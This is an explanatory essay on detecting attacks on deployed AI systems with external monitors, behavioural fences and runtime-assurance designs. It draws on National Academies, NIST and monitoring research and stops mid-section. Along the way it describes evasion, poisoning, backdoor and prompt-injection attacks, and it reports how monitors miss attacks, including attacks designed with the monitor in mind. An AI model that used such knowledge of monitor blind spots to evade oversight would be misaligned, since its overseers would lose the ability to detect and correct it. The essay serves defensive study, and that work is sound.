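# Using external monitors and behavioural fences to detect attacks on deployed AI systems

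## The claim that outside monitoring can expose an attack on an AI system

External monitoring of an AI system uses a separate component to track the system's inputs, outputs and actions and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Fencing means setting a limit on the system's behaviour and building a mechanism to enforce it. Engineers use both to guard against malfunction. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on technical questions, proposed also using them to detect attacks on the AI.

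*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies committee's report to the Department of the Air Force, says that "external observation and fencing of AI behavior" can identify adversarial AI. It says the department must include both in its test and evaluation (T&E), the trials and analysis that decide whether a system is fit for use. The chapter covers the idea in one sentence, without arguing for it or defining fencing.

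It is far from obvious that outside monitoring can expose an attack on an AI system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still lists detecting attacks on a model among the field's ongoing challenges.

### Where the claim comes from

The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) is the proceedings of a June 2022 workshop. It sets out the study committee's goals, which were to compare how the Air Force and industry test AI, consider examples of "AI corruption" in operation and under cyberattack, and recommend research that might improve detection and mitigation.

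The Air Force traditionally tests systems in two stages. Developmental testing checks a design against its technical specification, and operational testing then has representative users try the system in conditions as close to combat as possible. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the same report, concludes that this sequence fails for AI. According to the chapter, a deployed model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Testing before deployment is therefore not enough, and somebody has to notice during operations when the model departs from its expected performance. This argument supports the use of monitors but does not concern attacks.

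The National Academies committee found no standard definition of AI corruption and wrote its own, which includes attacks by enemies. It defines AI corruption as any manipulation of a system's data, software or hardware, whether "deliberate or unintentional", that has one of three effects: the system gives missing, inaccurate or misleading results, its users lose some or all use of it, or it reveals hidden information from its training or configuration.

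The word "unintentional" makes this definition very wide. Corruption includes fog that distorts a sensor, a hardware fault, and an intruder breaking into the server that runs the model. A monitor that detects corruption in this sense has not necessarily detected an adversary.

The chapter comes closest to describing a mechanism shortly before the claim, in a passage on what the committee calls monitoring or watchdog systems. A watchdog compares the AI's output with operational limits that engineers set in advance. If the output exceeds a limit, the watchdog takes control and keeps the system within bounds. The committee describes this as a common approach and likens it to the guardrails that OpenAI placed on ChatGPT, though it adds that guardrails on GPT-4 seemed to reduce accuracy. It also says that the feasibility of such monitoring, including its use to detect attacks, is still being researched.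 This is slightly at odds with the unqualified "can" and "must" in the next few pages.

### How an adversary attacks an AI component

An AI model is usually one part of a larger system. In a drone that looks for vehicles, for example, a camera takes pictures, and ordinary software crops them and passes them to the model. The model returns a label with a confidence score, and more software compares that label with radar or a map before anything reaches a pilot's screen or the flight controls. The committee gives the example of an object-detection model inside a larger targeting system on a weapons platform. Each connection in a system like these is a possible entry point for an attacker and a place where a defender can monitor for attacks. The committee thinks conventional break-ins through these connections are the most likely danger and often outweigh attacks specific to AI.

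Attacks specific to AI exploit the fact that a model learns its behaviour from data. Vassilev and colleagues sort these attacks by the attacker's goal, by what the attacker knows and controls, and by whether the attack happens during training or after deployment. They also separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Five kinds of attack matter most for the claim about monitoring.

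In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's input, but not the model itself, so that the model produces the wrong output. Researchers misled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. In the best-known result of this kind, a model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, although any driver can still recognise it as a stop sign.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker adds misleading examples to the training data or changes the labels on existing ones. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new mail, so that it would let later malicious messages through. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall will usually show up in ordinary measures of accuracy, but some poisoning changes the answer only for a handful of chosen cases.

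A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular input pattern, the trigger, is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them, and the classifier learned to give the new label to any picture containing the patch. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor without access to the victim's training data, by offering a ready-made model that already contains it. The trigger has to be rare in normal use for the backdoor to stay secret, and the National Academies committee accepts that nobody can test for every possible trigger. The committee suggests using monitors that look for degraded performance during operation, and testing those monitors with a simulated backdoor.

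Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel, as text. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in the material. Suppose a language model helps someone with their email. An attacker sends that person a message containing instructions to forward certain emails to an outside address, and the model forwards them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions. The danger grows when the model is an agent, meaning it acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account, because the attacker can then use those tools.

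In a model inversion attack, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct what a typical member of some class looked like in the training data. An enemy who did this to a vehicle-recognition model might get a fair idea of which vehicles the Air Force can recognise, and from what angles. The reconstructions resemble the training images but aren't copies of them. The National Academies committee uses the term more loosely, for reverse-engineering a model's inner workings in general. The NIST taxonomy has a separate term, model extraction, for stealing the details of the model itself.

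### Which attacks are practical

In Finding 5-1, the committee concludes that existing research covers attacks that require unimpeded access to the underlying model, and that the ordinary protections of a fielded Air Force system make such attacks unlikely to be practical.

The body of the chapter partly contradicts this finding. Neither model inversion nor changing the scene in front of a sensor requires unimpeded access. An attacker can also develop an attack on a more accessible model and use it against the target, because attacks on one model often work on another. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also describe evasion methods that require only the ability to send the model inputs and see its answers, typically with fewer than a thousand queries. So the finding describes the research too narrowly. It may still be right about many Air Force systems, since an enemy who cannot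 query a model gains little from a method that relies on queries.

The behaviour of real attackers also gives some support to the committee's distinction between academic and practical attacks. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues report, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had not been able to classify confidently, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

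Finding 5-2, on defences, is less encouraging. Researchers measure attacks and defences on benchmark datasets, which the committee considers inadequate for simulating attacks in operation. Making a model more robust often makes it perform worse, and nobody understands this trade-off well, even on the benchmarks. Above all, designers build defences against known attacks, and the committee judges these defences ineffective against novel ones. NIST describes a similar pattern in evasion, where researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against fairly weak attackers, and stronger attackers have then broken them.

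This second finding is probably the best reason for wanting a safeguard outside the model, although the committee does not make the connection. A defence trained to recognise particular attacks may not work against a new one. A limit on altitude, or on the size of a bank transfer, can still work if somebody has chosen the right limit.

### Two meanings of adversarial AI

The phrase "adversarial AI" can be confusing. Throughout the chapter, the committee uses it for attacks on AI systems, so in the claim about observation and fencing, identifying adversarial AI means recognising that an adversary is manipulating an AI system. In discussions of AI safety, people may use the same phrase for an AI that acts against its operator's instructions without any outsider's help.

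The claim is about AI systems that have been manipulated, not those that act against their operators on their own. When a manipulated system sets off an alarm, the investigator looks for an intruder, a doctored input or a tampered model. If the AI is acting on its own, there may be none of these to find. Evidence that a monitor catches one kind of trouble therefore does not necessarily show that it catches the other.

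### Monitor, fence and guardrail

People use these words loosely, as the committee does when it compares a watchdog that takes over control with the guardrails on a chatbot. We can tell the mechanisms apart by what each one reads and what it can stop. Together they make up the outer layer, which is everything engineers wrap around an AI component to watch or limit it.

| Component | What it reads | What it can stop |
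|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The AI's inputs, outputs or actions | Nothing by itself. It raises an alarm, and a person or another component has to act. |
| Fence | The quantity that it limits, such as position, speed or the size of a payment | Any action past the limit, whatever the cause |
| Guardrail | Text on its way into or out of a language model | That text. It can block a message or end the conversation. |

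On the drone, a monitor might compare the model's label for an object with the radar track and alert the operator when the two disagree. A fence might turn the aircraft back at the edge of a permitted area. A fence can also be a set of software permissions. Vassilev and colleagues suggest, for example, that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes work and let a model interact with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. They also describe guardrails in which developers use another language model to classify users' inputs and the main model's answers, and end the exchange when either looks harmful.

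Real products combine these parts. The committee's watchdog monitors the AI's output and, like a fence, takes control at a set limit. The two functions are still worth distinguishing, because a fence can protect a system without identifying what went wrong. It turns the drone back in the same way whether an enemy has interfered with the navigation signal or a technician has loaded the wrong map. The attempt to cross becomes evidence of an attack only if something records it and somebody investigates why it happened.

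All this assumes that the outer layer can access the data it needs. Chad Bieber, a tester from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, cautioned at the National Academies workshop that this access can't always be assumed. The AI may be embedded deep in a larger piece of software, and adding instruments later might change how that software operates. A buyer who wants an outer layer may therefore have to ask for access while the system is still being designed.

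### The argument, reconstructed

The committee gives no reasons for its conclusion in the chapter, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It sets out what would have to be true for the conclusion to follow.

1. An attack that matters changes something visible from outside the AI.
2. People can specify acceptable behaviour well enough that attacks cross the line and ordinary operation rarely does.
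3. Investigators can trace a crossing to an adversary.
4. The outer layer does not fail together with the AI.
5. Tests can show all this.

Therefore, outside observation and fencing can identify adversarial AI, and they belong in T&E.

The premise about visibility is true by definition if an attack "that matters" means one that somebody can see from outside. The committee's definition of corruption supplies an independent standard, by which an attack matters if it produces wrong results, makes the system unusable or exposes hidden information. It is then a question of fact whether each of these effects leaves a trace in the inputs, outputs, actions or surroundings.

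The premise about specification requires behavioural limits that give both a high detection rate (the share of attacks that raise an alarm) and a low false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that do), in conditions the designers could not fully foresee. These demands conflict because tightening the limits usually raises both rates.

External monitors and behavioural fences can identify an attack only if a fence crossing can be traced to an adversary. Without this, they might still prevent a great deal of harm, and an Air Force commander might be quite satisfied with them. But the committee wrote that these measures can identify adversarial AI, and its own definition of corruption includes fog and broken hardware as well as enemy action, so there must be some way to distinguish an attack from the other causes.

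The premise about joint failure is needed because an outer layer is also an engineered system, often software and sometimes another trained model. It may use the same camera as the AI, run on the same computer or come from the same supplier. If whatever defeats the AI also defeats the outer layer, no alarm will sound.

The outer layer identifies an attack only if all four premises hold, so modest weaknesses compound. If nine in ten attacks leave a visible trace, nine in ten of those cross the line, the outer layer is still working in nine in ten of those cases, and investigators correctly trace nine in ten of the resulting alarms, then the outer layer would identify 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of all attacks, or about 66 per cent. These figures are invented, but a designer who reports only one of the four rates omits most of what determines the result.

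The premise about testing supports the other half of the committee's sentence, that test and evaluation (T&E) must include observation and fencing. Testers can certify only what a trial can reveal, and here the trial has to simulate an attacker who has not yet acted and may already have studied the monitors and fences.

How strong the premises need to be depends on what "can" means. If it means that an outer layer sometimes exposes some attack, a single good example proves the claim. If it means that a commander may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that no one is interfering with the aircraft, every premise has to hold for nearly every attack that an enemy would think worth trying. The committee's "must" suggests that it meant more than occasional, lucky detection, though it never says how much more.

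## What an outside monitor can see of an attack

An attacker who deceives an image classifier makes it output a wrong label. A monitor can read the label but can't tell from the label alone that it is wrong, and a monitor on a moving vehicle has no correct answers to compare it with. According to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, engineers usually check instead whether the inputs or the mix of predictions have drifted from those in training, and treat drift as a sign that accuracy may have fallen. Whether a monitor can detect an attack on a perception system therefore depends on whether something measurable changes when the system's answer is wrong.

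### Scores and thresholds

Most monitors of this kind compute a score from the input or from the model's response to it, then raise an alarm if the score passes a fixed threshold. The score might measure how far a picture's brightness is from that of the training pictures, or how uncertain the classifier's label is.

Ordinary and attacked inputs usually have overlapping scores. Suppose ordinary pictures score between 0 and 6, and attacked ones between 4 and 10. A threshold of 6 causes no false alarms, but it misses every attack that scores below 6. A threshold of 4 catches all the attacks, but it also raises an alarm for every ordinary picture that scores above 4. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the designer needs a score that overlaps less between the two groups.

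Researchers often plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But an operator has to pick one threshold, and a detector with a high AUC may perform poorly at that threshold.

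An older benchmark shows that a detection rate can mislead on its own. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on a small neural network, using 79 test sets covering new classes, sensor noise, severe sensor failures, changed conditions and attacks. The attacks altered general photographs and images of German traffic signs with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error.

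| What the monitor checks | Photographs: detection rate | Photographs: false-alarm rate | Traffic signs: detection rate | Traffic signs: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well it can reconstruct the input | 71% | 89% | 41% | 22% |
| The network's internal activity | 84% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| The network's confidence | 19% | 14% | 98% | 92% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would have equal detection and false-alarm rates. Only the reconstruction monitor on traffic signs did clearly better. The monitor of internal activity caught every attacked sign because it raised an alarm for every sign. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that, across all the test sets, the three monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

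### What a monitor can compare against

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection compares each input with the model's training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple OOD monitor for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They measured four properties of every training picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. For each property, they marked the extreme values that were rare in training. The monitor raises an alarm if a new picture has any of these extreme values.

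Under the heaviest random noise, the monitor rejected every picture, both the 82 per cent that the runway model got wrong and the 18 per cent it got right. In light fog, the model failed on 24 per cent of the pictures. The monitor caught a little over a third of those failures and also rejected many pictures that the model had read correctly. A monitor like this detects large changes to an image, but an attacker who keeps the four properties within their normal ranges won't trigger it.

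More elaborate detectors compare the model's internal representation of an input with those it produced in training, so they need access to the inside of the model and are only partly external. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason to doubt these detectors even when that access exists. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the representations of the two overlapped, and a standard distance measure had an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. In larger models, using only the most useful features improved detection considerably, but the features that worked best on one set of unusual images did worse on others. To choose the right features, the designer would have to know in advance what the unusual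 inputs look like, but in an attack the attacker chooses them.

A monitor can also use the classifier's own confidence. A classifier typically divides a total probability of 1 among its possible labels, and the monitor can raise an alarm when the top label gets a small share. Li and colleagues tested this and similar measures of confidence on 14 models. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of normal images, the monitors still accepted more than 60 per cent of foreign images on average. Confidence reflects how much better one label fits than the others, not whether any of them is right. An ordinary photograph of two objects can produce low confidence, while a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. Attackers can also search for alterations that produce confident mistakes.

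A second sensor gives the monitor information that does not come through the model. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile robot that must not collide with people. The monitor uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compares it with the robot's braking distance. If an attack makes the camera model miss a person, the laser still measures the distance to the nearest obstacle.

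This only works if the second sensor can detect the feature being checked. A laser can detect an object beside the road, but it can't distinguish "stop" from "50" on a flat sign. According to the 2021 benchmark, the same limit applies to image classification in general, where there is usually no other sensor or conventional software that could confirm the label.

The monitor also has to compare the second sensor's data with something the attack changes. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues assumed that satellite positioning and motion sensors would be available, and used their data to check that the aircraft was on a normal approach, for example that it was at most three nautical miles out and rolling no more than ten degrees to either side. Corrupting the pictures did not change the position data, so this monitor could not detect the corruption. A monitor that compared the satellite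 position with the position calculated from the runway image might have detected it.

Other checks rely on how the physical world behaves over time. A lorry does not disappear for a tenth of a second or turn into a bicycle, so a monitor can flag objects that flicker in and out of the model's output, change label between frames, or have an implausible size or position. Dario and colleagues note that such checks tend to be specific to one application and need expert knowledge of it. The checks should work best against an attack that affects only a few frames. A sticker on a real road sign is there in every frame, and if it produces the same wrong label each time, the monitor will find no discontinuity.

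Finally, a monitor can compare a system's new decisions with its earlier ones. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proposes keeping a record of past inputs and decisions. For each new input, the monitor looks up similar ones and raises an alarm if the system decided differently about them. One suggested use is a spam filter that warns the user when it gives different verdicts on two messages with similar meanings. This approach could help detect evasion attacks because the attacker usually wants the altered input to stay close to an ordinary one. However, the monitor can make the comparison only if the ordinary version is already in the record, and somebody still has to work out which decision was wrong after an alarm.

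### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Several of these monitors measure how unusual an input is, but the operator wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. An input is out of distribution if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data, and out of model scope if the particular model gets it wrong. A model may correctly label a picture unlike anything in its training data and mislabel one that looks typical.

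It can also be hard to say which inputs are out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues progressively brightened the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, 55 and then 38. There is no obvious point at which the pictures stop resembling the training data. Errors are much easier to define, since a researcher with the correct labels can count them.

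Their main experiment tested how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector. Nobody has one, but researchers can simulate it in a test because they know which inputs they added. The team combined each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, the similar but hundred-class CIFAR-100, and the house-number collection SVHN, with nine sets of foreign inputs. Three sets came from other collections and showed classes the model had not been trained on, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contained pictures altered by evasion attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios.

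Even for unknown classes, the perfect out-of-distribution detector missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors in most scenarios, and it missed more for altered and attacked pictures. All the missed errors were on ordinary pictures, which such a detector is supposed to accept.

For example, the network is 94 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs and 55 per cent accurate on brightened copies. On 10,000 of each, it makes about 600 errors on the originals and 4,500 on the copies. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the copies and accepts all the originals, so it catches 4,500 of the 5,100 errors, or 88 per cent, but also discards 5,500 correct answers on the copies.

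Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, two that used the network's internal representations and four that used its outputs. The ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting errors or on detecting foreign (out-of-distribution, or OOD) inputs. A monitor called Outside-the-Box draws a box around the internal values seen in training and flags anything outside it. It caught the largest share of errors, but the OOD results did not show this. Someone who chose a monitor by its OOD scores could therefore pick the wrong one.

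A monitor can be trained to predict errors directly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, added haze and blur to pictures of road signs in many combinations and measured how accurate a sign classifier was on each. They then trained a second network to predict the accuracy band from the picture alone. In their example, a vehicle drives normally if the predicted accuracy is above 70 per cent, slows down between 70 and 40, and stops driving itself below 40. This design is sensible for bad weather, but it depends on the designers having thought of the relevant kinds of damage, and an evasion attack might leave the picture looking clear.

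Monitors designed to catch errors can still reject many correct answers. In their 2026 runway test, which did not include an attacker, Dario and colleagues combined the checks on flight position and image properties with a third monitor that looked for abnormal values inside the model. The runway model made mistakes on 20 per cent of 2,212 undamaged synthetic pictures. The three monitors caught about half of these mistakes, but they also rejected nearly four in ten of the pictures the model had read correctly, or 31 per cent of the full set. The team considers this level of availability too low for safety-critical use.

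For the National Academies committee's claim, errors are the more relevant thing to detect, because an attack that leaves the model's answer correct has usually achieved little. But a monitor that detects errors responds the same way to an error caused by an attack as to one the model makes without being attacked.

### Inputs built to look ordinary

Evasion attacks are especially hard to detect because the attacker can try to keep the input close to normal while changing the model's answer. Two 2026 evaluations tested monitors against such attacks.

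Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, built a monitor as a small hardware circuit, separate from the software that runs the model. It checks eight measurements: two of the input, three of the model's internal activity and three of its output, including its confidence. The designers record the normal range of each measurement for each label the model can give. The monitor raises an alarm if any measurement falls outside its range for the label given. To keep the false-alarm rate at about 1 per cent, the designers divide that 1 per cent equally among the upper and lower ends of the eight ranges, so each end excludes only the most extreme 0.06 per cent or so of normal values.

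The team attacked an image classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes a series of small changes to the image, each chosen to increase the model's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. At the 1 per cent setting, the eight measurements could not reliably identify successful attacks from single pictures. This was a fairly favourable test for the monitor, because the attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not use any knowledge of the monitor.

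The same monitor did much better when an attacker corrupted the model's stored weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Corruption that badly damaged accuracy set off repeated alarms, while harmless changes set off few more alarms than a clean model did. The monitor has more chances to detect damaged weights than a single altered picture, because the damage affects one input after another until somebody reloads the model.

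*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The monitor checks whether the robot's actions are consistent with its written plan. When an attack replaced objects named in the text, the monitor caught every case at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When FGSM altered the camera image instead, the monitor caught only 19 to 38 per cent of cases, even at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.69. This is probably because a misleading image can affect both the plan and the action, making them wrong but consistent with each other. Against text attacks designed with the monitor in mind, the detection rate fell below the false-alarm rate.

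### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Better monitors than these may be hard to build. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting a manipulated picture is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it appears, even though a monitor only has to raise an alarm.

His proof starts with a measure of distance between pictures and a limit, ε, on how far the attacker's altered picture can be from the original. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject its input. It is robust for an original picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. The requirement to label x correctly excludes a detector that rejects everything.

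Tramèr shows that anyone with such a detector can construct a classifier that never rejects and is still right about every altered version within distance ε/2. It works as follows:

1. The classifier receives a picture z, which is at most ε/2 from the original x, and runs the detector on it.
2. If the detector accepts z, the classifier uses the detector's label. This label must be right, because z is well within distance ε of x.
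3. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x is within that distance and the detector accepts x.
4. The classifier uses the label of whichever accepted picture it finds. That picture is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so the picture is at most ε from x. The detector never accepts a picture in that range with a wrong label, so the answer is right.

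The halving happens because the two distances in the last step add up. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half that number. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε, though the detector may reject some ordinary pictures that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

The search in step 3 would take an impractical amount of computation for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a classifier that anyone could use. One could object that the theorem therefore has little bearing on practical detectors, which might be easy to build even if practical robust classifiers are not.

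Tramèr replies that the construction needs no additional training data. Evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and researchers knew of no way to make classifiers more robust by spending unlimited computation on each picture. He admits that this leaves the question open. Even so, a claim to detect nearly all attacks at a given distance deserves about as much suspicion as a claim to classify them correctly at half that distance.

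He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One detector from 2019 reportedly handled 75 per cent of photographs correctly when an attacker could move them by a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30 per cent. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks rather than an adaptive attacker, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

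Defences with mathematical guarantees were much closer to what the theorem predicts. A detector with such a guarantee reached 37 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and a classifier with one reached 39 per cent when the limit was 4 steps. These figures are now dated, but the theorem does not depend on them.

The proof does not cover every kind of evasion attack. Step 4 requires that two short distances add up to at most a known longer one. Researchers usually measure a sticker or patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure lacks that property, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to detect the stickers on a stop sign.

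### Whether a second sensor escapes the result

Tramèr's argument works for any input and any suitable measure of distance, so it also covers systems with a second sensor, though he does not discuss them. We can treat a camera picture and a laser reading as one combined input, and define distance so that any change to the laser reading exceeds the attacker's limit. By the theorem, a detector that uses both sensors and withstands changes to the picture up to a given size can then be turned into a classifier that uses both and withstands changes half as large.

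The theorem is less discouraging when the system also has a laser reading that the attacker can't alter. By the theorem, detection is nearly as hard as classification, and robust classification from a camera picture alone is very hard. With the laser, it may be easy for some questions. To decide whether there is an obstacle ahead, for example, the system can rely on the laser and mostly ignore the camera. Detecting a manipulated picture is then easy too, because the monitor only has to notice that the camera model finds a clear road while the laser detects an object at twelve metres.

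The same reasoning applies to physical checks. A monitor can calculate whether an object could have moved the way the model reports. This adds little protection if all the monitor's data come from the manipulated images, because the attacker may be able to produce a false but plausible path. If the monitor uses speed or distance measurements from an instrument the attacker can't influence, the false path has to match those measurements too. None of the experiments described here tested a cross-sensor check against an attacker, so this conclusion is based on how the checks work, not on measured detection rates.

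An outside monitor seems most likely to detect an attack when the model's wrong answer conflicts with information the attacker does not control, even if the input looks normal. If the model misses an obstacle, a laser reading could reveal the error. If it reads a stop sign as a speed limit, a map that shows a stop sign at that junction could do the same. But the map will not show a temporary sign put up that morning, so the monitor may have nothing to check the wrong label against.

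## Fences that limit what a physical system may do

A fence can work without determining whether the AI's answer is right. If a camera model misreads a stop sign, the vehicle drives on towards the junction, and a fence can act on its speed and position without reading the sign. The designer only has to specify which speeds and positions are acceptable, and can calculate many of these limits from the laws of motion. Physical systems are therefore the easiest case for the premise about specification, which requires limits that attacks cross but ordinary operation rarely crosses.

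### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

Control engineers designed fences of this kind long before anyone wanted to control aircraft with neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269* (2021), trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. In a Simplex system, the machine is normally run by a controller that performs well but is too complicated for engineers to verify. When the machine gets too close to a limit, a simpler controller takes over. It may perform less well, but engineers have good evidence that it is safe.

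Engineers now call this arrangement runtime assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published an aviation standard for it in 2017 and revised that standard in 2021 as F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The standard places four components around a "complex function", meaning any function that has not gone through the accepted checks on aircraft design. One of its examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

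1. The input manager checks incoming data before the other components use it. It marks impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares independent measurements to see whether they fit together.
2. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the complex function's output, with a threshold and selects who should be in control.
3. The switch passes on commands from the selected source and no other.
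4. The recovery function produces commands that keep the aircraft safe, for example by climbing away from the ground.

The designer sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses it, the fence has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the recovery function takes over. After a takeover, the aircraft may return inside the threshold, and the AI may get control back. The aircraft may also stay between the two limits with the recovery function still in control, or cross the outer limit despite the recovery attempt.

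The fence needs no information about how the AI works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, stress that a properly verified mechanism keeps the system safe whatever the main controller does. This is an advantage against an attacker, because the designer of a speed limit doesn't have to predict whether a doctored image or a planted backdoor will make the AI drive too fast.

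However, the fence itself has to be trustworthy. Nagarajan and colleagues say its components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. The guarantee also applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model.

A fence can also correct the AI's commands instead of replacing the AI. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that pass a safe command through unchanged and replace an unsafe one with the closest safe command possible. A Simplex switch records when it took over, while a filter can record how far each command was from a safe one. If someone reviews that record, a long run of small corrections might reveal a problem before any serious failure.

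### Why the fence must act early

Suppose a car must not hit a wall. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of states that satisfy this rule at a given moment the constraint set. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which the available controller can keep the car from ever hitting the wall.

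For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, we can calculate the edge of the safe set. Let v be its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the rate at which they slow it. The vehicle travels vt during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so it needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a.

A vehicle moving at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², travels 7 metres during the delay and 14 metres while braking. The fence therefore has to act when the obstacle is 21 metres away. If it acts at 20 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle even though every component worked.

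The result depends on the assumptions:

| Situation | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s, dry road | 7 m | 14 m | 21 m |
| The AI accelerates at 4 m/s² throughout the delay | 7.5 m | 18.3 m | 25.8 m |
| Wet road, braking at 3.5 m/s² | 7 m | 28 m | 35 m |
| 28 m/s, dry road | 14 m | 56 m | 70 m |

The row with the accelerating AI matters if an adversary may be manipulating it, because a manipulated controller could speed up during the half-second delay before the switch takes effect. A designer who thinks only of malfunctions might assume that the vehicle holds its speed during that time. To guarantee safety against any controller, the designer has to allow for the worst command the AI could give during the delay.

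On the wet road, a vehicle whose fence acts at 21 metres still hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s. A limit of 35 metres in all weather would be safer, but on a dry road the fence would take over before a driver had begun an ordinary stop. Braking gently, at 3 m/s², to stop just short of the obstacle means starting about 33 metres away. A fence that measures the road's grip and recalculates its limit would interfere less, but it would depend on that measurement.

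ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, including the time needed to choose and start a recovery function. It also requires them to map the operating conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. The aircraft may use the complex function only where both are possible. This requirement is demanding for an aircraft that has no safe equivalent of stopping to switch to when a monitor detects misbehaviour.

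A recovery can itself do harm. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the German Aerospace Center's design for a low-altitude cargo drone, which ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. This protects people in nearby towns, but if the alarm is false, the operator loses the flight and possibly the drone.

Two fences can also conflict. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, studies a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation, with one fence to prevent collisions and another to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. If the lead aircraft turns towards the other near the boundary, the manoeuvre that avoids a collision might cross the boundary. ASTM requires a priority scheme for such cases and suggests choosing the recovery with the lowest risk.

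### A neural network on the runway

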